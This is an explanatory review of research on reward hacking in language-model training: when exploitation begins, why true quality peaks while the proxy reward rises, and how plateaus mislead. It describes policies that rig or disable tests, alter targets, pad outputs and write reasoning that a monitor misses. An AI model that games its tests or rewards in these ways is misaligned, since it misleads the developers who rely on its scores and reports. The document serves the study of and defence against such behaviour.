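Developers who use an ordinary judge have no separate bonus to watch. Wang and colleagues therefore built an AI agent that estimates when exploitation began from the prompts, responses and total scores in training logs. Its estimates were within 16 steps for five of the six onsets, but 82 steps late for the gradual format onset. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning at 16 evenly spaced steps, flagged nothing in any of the three HealthBench runs.

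### How common the exploit is at the start

If training amplifies whatever the policy already does, an exploit that is common at the start should take over sooner. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests this. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B on a programmed reward with a hidden bonus for using a particular word. In the simplest version, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the bonus word changed with each run.

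| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

Being rare at the start of training delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. A forest story has no obvious reason to mention "Tuesday", yet the word appeared in 47.7% of the stories by step 100, and that share was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that no starting rate is low enough to be safe.

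When scaled to match "forgotten", the growth equation correctly predicts about 18 steps for "midnight". It predicts only 26 for "copper" and 29 for "Tuesday", so these rare words took much longer than simple exponential growth would suggest. One reason is that the policy had to generate them first, and with batches of 128, "Tuesday" would initially appear in about one step in five. The lowest rates are also uncertain. All six percentages are multiples of 1 in 640, and if the company sampled 640 stories, the three rarest words appeared in only three, two and one of them.

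*SimHack* reports a less orderly pattern in 325 runs on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The programmed reward gave 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 more for code that passed either the real tests or a weaker check. In all but 20 runs, the weaker check called a test function that the prompt named but did not show, so the policy could write its own. In those 20, the check used only the examples printed in the prompt, so the policy could copy their answers into its code.

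The onset in this study is the first step at which at least half the samples are exploits, so exploitation is well established by then. Exploits here include failed attempts to rig the tests and correct programs with a rigged test function, as well as successful cheating.

Some policies that exploited the reward more before training took substantially longer to reach half than policies that had rarely exploited it. Onset by this measure also changed when the researchers used the same starting policy but changed the order of the prompts, the number of samples or the learning rate (which sets the size of each update).

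The two findings are compatible. Prime Intellect kept the model, prompt and training method fixed and varied only the word, so the starting rate was the main thing that could affect the timing. The *SimHack* runs also differed in how fast the exploit grew. Under the growth equation, if one exploit starts at 0.1% but grows twice as fast as another that starts at 1%, it reaches 50% in about three-quarters of the time. Other differences in the set-up can therefore easily outweigh a tenfold difference in starting rate.

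Chance also affects when exploitation starts. *SimHack* mainly aims to predict onsets before a run begins, using a simulator that tracks how likely the policy is to solve, exploit or fail each problem. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight training set-ups with the larger one. The average error was 11.3%. One set-up had an error of exactly zero, probably because most of its runs, real and simulated, never reached half and so were counted as reaching it at the last step. Without that set-up, the average error is 12.9%.

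For comparison, the researchers took ten real runs of each set-up and used the median onset of five to predict the median of the other five. These predictions were off by 23.5% on average. Identical set-ups can produce quite different onsets, so an experiment that reports a single run may not show the typical one.

### Difficulty, order and the number of samples

Prime Intellect argues that reward hacking comes from training dynamics as well as badly specified rewards. In its account, the intended task and the exploit compete for influence over each update. While the policy can still improve at the task, differences in task performance account for much of the difference in reward between responses. If the task score has reached its maximum, or the task is too hard for the policy to make progress, nearly all of the difference in reward comes from whether a response uses the exploit.

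The company tested this by asking for short texts that met several requirements, such as using no commas or having exactly five sentences. The hidden bonus was for the word "silver". Only the scoring of the requirements changed between runs.

| Task score | How it behaved in training | Steps until half the responses had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass only if every requirement is met | stuck near 0 | 38 |
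| Easiest requirement only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass if any one requirement is met | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The order fits the argument and the way GRPO magnifies small differences between otherwise equal scores. But each row is based on a single step count, and the two runs with an improvable task differ by 19 steps, while the faster of them differs from the runs with an easy task by 7 to 11. The result for the nearly impossible task is more convincing because it agrees with what Golechha and colleagues saw when they switched to harder problems.

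Another run added a rule against any word containing the letter "v". This made "silver" a violation, yet the policy exploited the bonus more. The rule also excluded many ordinary words, which limited how high the task score could go. Telling the model not to write about metals also backfired, as exploitation started at step 41 instead of step 64.

These experiments are good evidence that training dynamics affect when an exploit starts. The specification is just as important, because nothing would have pushed the policy towards "silver" without the reward's bonus for it.

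The order of the prompts also affects when exploitation starts. In *SimHack*, policies that started with the easiest problems, a common design, reached onset earlier than under many of the other orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves all the hard problems until late, when correct programs are scarce and compete little with exploits the policy has already found. They used the simulator to choose four other orders, and in real runs onset came 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard ones.

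With more samples per prompt, exploitation started at an earlier training step, as one would expect for a rare exploit. But a run with 64 samples per prompt generates four times as many responses per step as a run with 16, so exploitation may not have started after fewer total responses.

Exploits also spread between problems. In the runs where the policy could copy the example answers, most of the programs that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong solutions at first. Programs that plainly copied the answers were much rarer, but they came to dominate. The simulator estimates how much an exploit on one problem raises the chance of exploits on the rest. The problem it ranked highest was to count the ways to colour a grid, and one sampled solution returned the right numbers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. A low average exploit rate at the start can therefore be misleading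 if exploits spread easily from a few of the prompts to the others.

### Signs before the exploit becomes common

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) asked whether a policy learns about the flaws in its reward before it starts exploiting them regularly. They call this learned ability PRIME. Their main policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and the programmed reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite. The suite had three loopholes, one of which let a program return an object that compares as equal to anything. A complete suite supplied the gold reward.

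An exploit in this study is a program that scores at least 0.8 on the incomplete suite and below 0.1 on the complete one. The onset of exploitation is the first of two consecutive evaluations in which at least 25% of programs are exploits. It came at about step 164.

At successive points in training, the researchers showed the policy a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there was a way it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the answers. Using a threshold of 0.25 for each ability, the policy could judge correctness by about step 27, predict whether the tests would accept a program by step 47, and explain the exploit by step 103. Measurements of the policy's internal activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, put these abilities slightly earlier, at steps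 22, 43 and 96.

The answers also helped predict later exploitation. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of programs were exploits, the exploit rate 20 steps later was about 5% for those with low combined scores on the three questions and 37% for those with high combined scores.

The scores seem to track a policy's ability to explain exploits rather than its inclination to use them. When Beigi and colleagues switched an already exploiting policy to the gold reward, its exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its scores on the questions hardly changed. The ability still appears to contribute to the exploits, because removing the corresponding patterns from the activations cut the exploit rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary coding accuracy.

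After 80 steps on the gold reward, the researchers put the policy back on the flawed one. It reached the onset threshold again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Starting from a 3% exploit rate gave it an advantage, but the result still suggests that a low exploit rate does not mean the policy has unlearned the exploit.

The share of programs passing the complete suite also began to fall before the official onset of exploitation, when exploits reached 25%. It peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and fell for about 60 steps before the onset. During those steps, the policy wrote more programs that passed the incomplete suite but only part of the complete one. The strict definition does not count these programs as exploits, so it places the onset rather late.

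The first exploits often look like mistakes. Beigi and colleagues examined the policy's reasoning about a fixed set of exploits at different points in training. At step 40, the reasoning treated them as correct solutions 82% of the time. By step 200, this had fallen to 14%, and the reasoning usually described them as wrong. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, saw a similar change while training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits. At an early checkpoint, the reasoning for 35 of 56 exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 32 of 192 at a later one. More complicated exploits also tended to appear later. Because this was supervised training, the results don't show when exploitation starts under reinforcement learning, but they suggest that a monitor looking for stated intent would miss many of the earliest cases.

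### Models that start late or never

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight language models with a programmed reward that the models could exploit. The task was to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with a few given numbers. Each model could edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test. The reward depended on whether the test passed, while a separate check, not used in training, showed whether the arithmetic was right. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the reward. The other six models improved at the actual task.

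The result changed when the researchers first trained the models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) had passed by cheating. The models still started reinforcement learning with an exploit rate of almost zero, but several began exploiting within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B eventually did so in 80 to 90% of their responses, while Llama 3.1 8B never did.

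To separate the effect of the share of exploits from that of dataset size, Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5, 10 or 20% were exploits. All three models began exploiting the reward latest after training on the 5% set. The number of exploits seems to matter less than their share. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20% exploitation after training on the large dataset, which had about 190 exploits, but reached about 80% after training on a small one with 100.

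Imitation also influenced which exploit the policy used. Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on examples of o4-mini disabling the test, did the same, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned without examples, changed the target number to one it could reach. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) later used the same task with 10% cheating demonstrations and also found that a policy trained only on the flawed reward quickly learned to exploit it.

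Some attempts to produce reward hacking have largely failed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole, each with hints in the problem text. EleutherAI tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, again with a programmed reward. The models learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In the run shown, the gap between scores on the flawed check and a secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the flawed check had missed.

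Lack of ability does not fully explain this. After supervised training on 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of a different set of exploits when the prompt asked for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI speculates that Qwen's tendency to exploit changes more slowly.

The Qwen3 models in *SimHack* exploited their tests readily, while the GPT-OSS models that Golechha and colleagues prepared with synthetic documents never did so regularly. The loopholes may explain more of this difference than the model family does, so the results don't show that one family is safe and the other prone to cheating. In most *SimHack* runs, one trick worked on every problem, so each success could reinforce its use on all of them. EleutherAI's 26 loopholes each needed a different trick, which leaves less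 reinforcement for any one of them. Neither group tested this explanation.

Model size is also an unreliable guide to when exploitation starts. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies of different sizes on nine flawed programmed rewards, using an Atari game and simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-sugar control. In four of the nine cases, larger policies abruptly switched to a different strategy and the true reward dropped sharply. For example, when the programmed traffic reward was average speed, only the larger policies blocked the on-ramp.

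These jumps occurred between separately trained policies of different sizes, so they do not show when exploitation starts within a single training run. Pan and colleagues did vary training length in the Atari game. The proxy and true rewards first rose together, and then further training on the proxy lowered the true reward.

Beigi and colleagues found a similar dependence on size. Their policy's final exploit rate was 8% with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% with 7 billion and 65% with 14 billion. In *Countdown-Code*, however, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct exploited the test without any examples, while the 7-billion-parameter model from the same series did not. A larger model may be better at finding exploits, but it is also better at the task and so may have less to gain from them.

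### What brings the onset forward or holds it back

The best-supported cause of early exploitation is that the policy already produces the exploit, or has recently imitated someone who did. Two groups varied this while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed, and both found large effects. Exploitation also starts earlier when honest attempts at the task earn almost no reward, and when loopholes are easy to use and work on every prompt. The evidence on loopholes comes mostly from comparisons between studies that differ in other ways.

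Exploitation tends to start late when the policy has trouble producing the exploit, or when the exploit mostly accompanies poor answers. It also seems to start later when the policy can steadily improve at the task, but the evidence for this is a handful of short runs with a very small model. Where researchers saw no onset, exploitation might still have started if the run had continued. For example, Prime Intellect would have seen no onset for "Tuesday" if it had stopped at step 50 and checked only whether the word had reached half the stories.

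CHERRL is the only one of these experiments with a learned reward, and its bonus is all or nothing, for features that the policy often had to discover. Many errors in a real reward model don't work this way. Every response has a length, for instance, so a policy can start to gain reward from a bias towards long answers in the first batch. The closest comparison is "whisper", which was in 84% of the stories before training and so had already passed the threshold at step 0. The policy doesn't have to discover a bias like this, and the onset depends mainly on how much padding a researcher will accept before calling it an exploit.

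## Why true quality peaks while the measured reward still rises

In the summariser example, quality peaks when the harm from extra padding cancels the benefit from extra coverage. The proxy reward is usually still rising at that point.

To see why, define the error as the amount by which the proxy overstates quality:

gold reward = proxy reward − error

The slope of the gold reward is then the slope of the proxy minus the slope of the error. The gold reward has a slope of zero at its peak, so the proxy and the error must have equal slopes there. If the error is still growing at that point, the proxy must still be rising.

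For example, let t count training steps and take

proxy = 1 − e^(−t/100)

error = 0.5(1 − e^(−t/400))

Both curves level off, but the error takes four times as long to do so. Their slopes are equal when e^(−t/100)/100 = e^(−t/400)/800, which gives t = (400/3) × ln 8, or about 277.

| t | Proxy | Error | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 277 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
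| 400 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 800 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 1,600 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Gold reward peaks at 0.69, when the proxy has reached 94% of its ceiling. After that, the proxy rises by only another 0.06 while the error grows by 0.25, so gold reward falls towards 0.50. Someone watching only the proxy would see slow but steady progress.

The equation is true by definition, so the argument depends entirely on the assumption that the error keeps growing for long enough. This assumption is plausible if the exploit spreads slowly, as in the example with three behaviours. The CHERRL runs with a biased judge show the same kind of divergence between total reward and clean score.

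### When quality does not peak

If the error levels off early, gold reward may never fall. With 50 in place of 400 in the example, the error's slope is below the proxy's at every step after the start, so gold reward keeps rising to the same final value of 0.50. A large gap between proxy and gold reward at the end of a run therefore doesn't show that quality ever declined.

A more accurate proxy delays the peak and shrinks the decline. If the error's ceiling is 0.1 instead of 0.5, gold reward peaks at about step 492 and falls only from 0.92 to 0.90. A constant error does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same amount to every score still ranks responses correctly, so choosing the best of more samples cannot systematically lower the quality of the chosen response.

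Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF. Some error in a learned reward is probably unavoidable, but whether quality falls depends on how that error grows and how long training continues.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways the true reward can change as best-of-n and similar methods select more strongly: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They prove that the curve has at most one turning point when the true reward is bounded and never negative.

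That claim is too general. Suppose a response has a gold reward of 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.999th, and 0 otherwise. The average gold reward is 0.90 for the best of 10 responses by proxy score, about 0.01 for the best of 1,000, and almost 1 for the best of a million, so it falls and then rises again. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-n if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which is a reasonable assumption about many reward models.

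In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy agree with the gold reward except on the highest-scoring responses, where better responses got lower proxy scores. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, a tuned, gentler selection rule beat plain best-of-n by about 10% with around 50 or more samples. The best of 50 samples falls in the top 5% about 92% of the time, so errors that rarely affect a typical response can affect most of the selected ones.

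### The founding measurement

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern with learned rewards. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

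They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Gold reward followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted separately for each of the two methods. This β is not the weight on the KL penalty. A larger α means more improvement, and a larger β means the improvement ends sooner.

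The peaks follow from setting the slopes to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at

d = α/(2β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

and the gold reward there is βd. Take α = 1 and β = 0.4 as an illustration. The peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Gold reward is then 1.79. It returns to its starting level at about 148 nats.

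The peak is broad in this example. Stopping at half or twice the best KL divergence loses less than 8% of the gain. But its position is very sensitive to β:

| β, with α = 1 | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 nats | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 20 nats | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 106 nats | 3.09 |

A developer who could not measure gold reward would need a very good estimate of β to know when to stop.

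The proxy score was still climbing when true quality peaked. At larger distances the proxy rose roughly in proportion to d, although Gao and colleagues never found a satisfactory formula for it. The slopes of the proxy and the error therefore meet because the error's growth speeds up while the proxy gains at a fairly steady rate per unit of d. In the earlier example, they met because the proxy slowed down until the error was growing faster.

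Gao and colleagues suggest that two kinds of error produce this pattern. Ordinary noise, as in the best-of-16 example, would explain the difference between the proxy's slope and α. They attribute the β term, and therefore the decline, mostly to the reward model failing on text unlike its training data. Heavy-tailed error is another possible cause.

The formulas came from trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, chosen using results for up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted gold reward for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start of training. It describes the peak and the decline better than the first few updates.

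### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave a higher peak and less over-optimisation. The coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size, roughly logarithmically. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every reward model, and only β fell as the models grew. According to the formula, a smaller β moves the peak further out and raises it.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance on held-out comparisons. Quadrupling the data substantially improved gold reward, but training on the same data four times instead of once had no effect. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, though Gao and colleagues say this contradicted some of their other internal results.

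Gao and colleagues found that policy size mattered little. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better responses than one with 1.2 billion, so it had less to gain, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. They compared only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence either way. Beigi and colleagues saw much more exploitation in larger policies, but their reward was programmed. The results may differ because writing a program that fools a test takes more skill than producing text that a reward model overrates.

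Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left gold reward unchanged. Its effect on gold reward was like stopping training earlier, because a strong penalty makes the policy settle closer to where it started. This agrees with the growth equation, in which a penalty also acts like a limit on training. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

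They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of replacing the reward model during training. Suppose developers split a run into k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, and train a new reward model on fresh judgements before each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term is the benefit of the fresh judgements. Under this formula, four rounds make the peak four times as high and put it four times as far out. The formula also implies that enough rounds would allow unlimited improvement, which is implausible. Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, and they did not test it.

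### A model in place of human judges

The gold reward in these experiments also comes from a model, and it makes mistakes. One sample prompt is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy ranked "A sponge" best of 10 responses, and the gold model scored it 0.48. The proxy's best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes letting in water and damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55.

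This is only one prompt, but it shows that a rising gold score can itself contain errors. If the proxy and gold models share a bias, exploiting it raises both scores, and people may start to rate the responses lower before the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the two models' errors may be correlated, and that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people really want, such as the one in the robot hand example.

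These problems suggest that the synthetic curves place the peak in real quality too late. But current reward models may be better than the ones in the experiment, which would move the peak later, so the measured positions should not be applied to other systems. The rise and fall in quality has better support, since Stiennon and colleagues found that real people's preference for the summaries fell under heavy optimisation.

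### Distance is not training time

The number of training steps it takes to reach a peak at 20 nats depends on how quickly KL divergence grows. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This made d about proportional to the number of steps, so a graph against steps would have much the same shape as one against d. With a strong penalty, KL divergence levelled off while training continued, so d was no longer proportional to the number of steps.

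KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and for the same degree of over-optimisation. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward. A policy can also diverge a long way through changes that affect neither reward, or change its behaviour substantially with a small, targeted adjustment.

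The KL measurement for best-of-n has a further problem. Gao and colleagues calculated KL divergence from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper limit. In their simplest example, a policy gives one of two answers with equal probability. The KL divergence of best-of-n from that policy cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, because selection can at most pick the better answer every time, yet the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

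The formula is accurate when each response is so unlikely that the samples rarely repeat. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short ones may not. Correcting the formula would move points horizontally without changing the gold reward at any n, so the peak would stay at the same height.

None of these objections to KL divergence affects the slope argument. If gold reward peaks at a checkpoint where the proxy is still rising, it does so whether the horizontal axis shows steps, samples or nats. The choice of axis matters only for claims about how far it is safe to optimize.

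### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy on human comparisons directly. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, in which each probability is proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r/β). Rearranged, this expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

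The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO can therefore put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy to predict which response people prefer. It needs no separate reward model and doesn't sample responses during training.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar peak with DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty weights. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one in the dataset, instead of using a gold reward.

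That share generally rose and then fell as the penalty became weaker. With weak penalties, most runs of the largest model did best only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO. Gao and colleagues saw no such difference between policies, but they kept the reward model the same size. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy improves both.

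Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a peak in true quality but don't favour either formula.

Ordinary training statistics gave little sign of the decline. With DPO and SLiC, the loss and the policy's accuracy at predicting people's choices had little relation to the quality of its summaries. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both.

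Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the comparisons, which cover a tiny share of possible responses. Suppose one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If A and B start out equally likely, the loss is lowest when they stay that way. A policy that gives each a probability of one half meets this condition, but so does one that almost always answers C and gives A and B equally small probabilities. In a small simulation with only one comparison, all three methods moved probability onto sequences that were not in the data. DPO can make unfamiliar text more likely without ever sampling it. A frozen reward model can also be wrong about such text, but training can reinforce the text only after the policy samples it.

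### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons reduced over-optimisation but could not give a clean rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. In its simplified model, each response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the policy knows only what M comparisons reveal. Its average improvement cannot exceed

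σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the limit on KL divergence and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt.

The two terms inside the minimum are separate limits. A policy that can move only K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect information about every response's true quality. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant one. Once K exceeds the second term, letting the policy move further has no guaranteed benefit. The useful limit on KL divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data adds only about 0.7 nats.

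A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They used each proxy to select from up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. Returns clearly diminish as the data grows, but the results for this proxy don't distinguish √(log M) from log M. The results for the larger proxies favour √(log M).

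The theory does more to explain why quality stops improving than why it then falls. Its proof uses a proxy that scores each response at its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. Such a proxy is accurate on average about the quality of the responses selected, so optimising it further cannot lower expected gold reward. A decline requires a reward model that makes worse use of its data than this proxy does. The experiments measured the height of the peak, but the recommended limit on KL divergence comes from the theory. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing samples. Neither the formula nor the recommended limit has yet been tested on a policy in training or with human labels.

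### Why more optimisation can change direction

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the peak geometrically. It represents each policy as a point in a many-dimensional space, whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If there are finitely many situations and actions, the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so each reward corresponds to a direction in the space.

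Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can go no further in that direction. It then moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

A summary with a length limit is a two-dimensional example. Let x be the share of the available space spent on main points and y the share spent on background, so x + y cannot exceed 1. Readers value the summary at 2x + y, but the reward model scores it at x + 2y.

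| Summary | x | y | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Space just used up | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Background only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

While there is room under the length limit, adding main points or background raises both the proxy reward and true quality. Once the space is full, the policy can raise the proxy only by replacing main points with background, which lowers true quality. The reward model's preferences are the same throughout, but its extra weight on background does harm only when adding one kind of content means cutting the other.

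Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

sin(θ) × the length of the proxy's direction

Below this value, the policy is moving at so wide an angle to the proxy that some possible true reward within θ of the proxy would fall. In the example, θ is about 37 degrees and the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance until the space is full and 0.71 afterwards, so the rule stops when the space fills, which is exactly the right point.

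The researchers tested the idea in small simulated environments with randomly generated programmed rewards. They varied how strongly each policy optimised its proxy, and true reward fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That percentage depends on how they generated the environments and proxies, so it is a poor guide to how often over-optimisation happens elsewhere. The results do show that optimising an imperfect reward often causes no decline in true reward.

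Stopping by the rule prevented every decline, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Under the rule, training has to stop as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. In the summary example, training would stop at the same point even if readers gave background more weight than the reward model does, although further training would have produced summaries those readers liked better.

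The rule would be difficult to apply to a language model because developers would have to estimate how often the policy produces each of an enormous number of possible texts. The guarantee also fails if they underestimate the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, but a developer who can collect enough of these judgements could also use them to track gold reward directly.

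## What an early plateau or a rising validation reward does and does not show

Developers who cannot keep a running gold score often judge a run by its proxy curves. A reward that levels off early can mean that training has finished or stalled, and a rising validation reward can mean that the policy is improving, but both patterns also occur while a policy exploits its reward. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the KL curve doesn't show which is happening, because KL divergence can stay within its planned limit while quality falls.

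### Why a reward curve flattens early

A reward curve plots the average reward over many responses. It goes flat if the policy stops changing, or if the policy keeps changing in ways that leave the average about the same.

The average reward can stay the same when the intended behaviour has reached its ceiling and an exploit is still rare, as in the middle of the three-behaviour example. Gold reward is then flat or has just begun to fall. At t = 10 in that example, exploits make up 2.8% of responses, so someone who reads 50 random responses will miss the exploit about a quarter of the time. Reading the highest-scoring responses works better, because the top 2% in the example are all exploits.

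Policies can also stall because every response in a group gets the same score, which makes all the advantages zero. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an extreme case with a programmed reward. A small Qwen model had to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters, and lost a point for every character above or below that. It soon filled every response with random numbers up to the limit of 256 tokens. All the responses were then the same length, so they all scored about −236, although the best possible score was 0. The reward went flat less than 1% of the way through the first pass over the data. Only the KL penalty still acted on the policy, so KL divergence dropped from its earlier peak to about 0.05.

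Equal scores within a group do not show what the gold reward is, because the responses could all be right, all wrong or all exploits. Developers can identify this cause of a plateau by measuring the share of groups with equal scores, and should count high-scoring and low-scoring groups separately. Ghosh and colleagues saw this share grow in their mathematics runs, especially with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Exact ties are most common with programmed rewards and yes-or-no judges, and rare with ordinary reward models.

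A KL penalty can also stop the curve from rising, when the charge for moving further cancels the gain in reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Two common ones start with probabilities of 49% each and have true values of 0.9 and 0.6. A rare one starts at 2% and has a true value of 0.4. The proxy score is 60% true value and 40% a score for something irrelevant. Suppose the irrelevant score is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others. The proxy scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the best policy depends on the penalty weight β:

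| Policy | Share of the rare response | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Plateau with β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Plateau with β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Plateau with β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Each plateau has a higher proxy reward than the starting policy, but the true value at the last plateau is far below the starting policy's. To test whether the KL penalty caused a plateau, developers can lower β and train briefly. If the reward promptly climbs again, the penalty was holding it back. With this cause, KL divergence settles at a level where the penalty balances the reward, whereas in the 20-character experiment it fell because the reward no longer had any effect.

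The proxy reward may also plateau because an exploit already earns the maximum score. Gold reward is then usually low, so even a small independent test should reveal the problem.

### Maximum reward within 100 steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used a learned reward to train a 7-billion-parameter policy to solve mathematics problems. Each reward model was a language model that read a solution and gave a final verdict of yes (1) or no (0). One version gave only the verdict, another judged each step first, and a third also explained its judgements.

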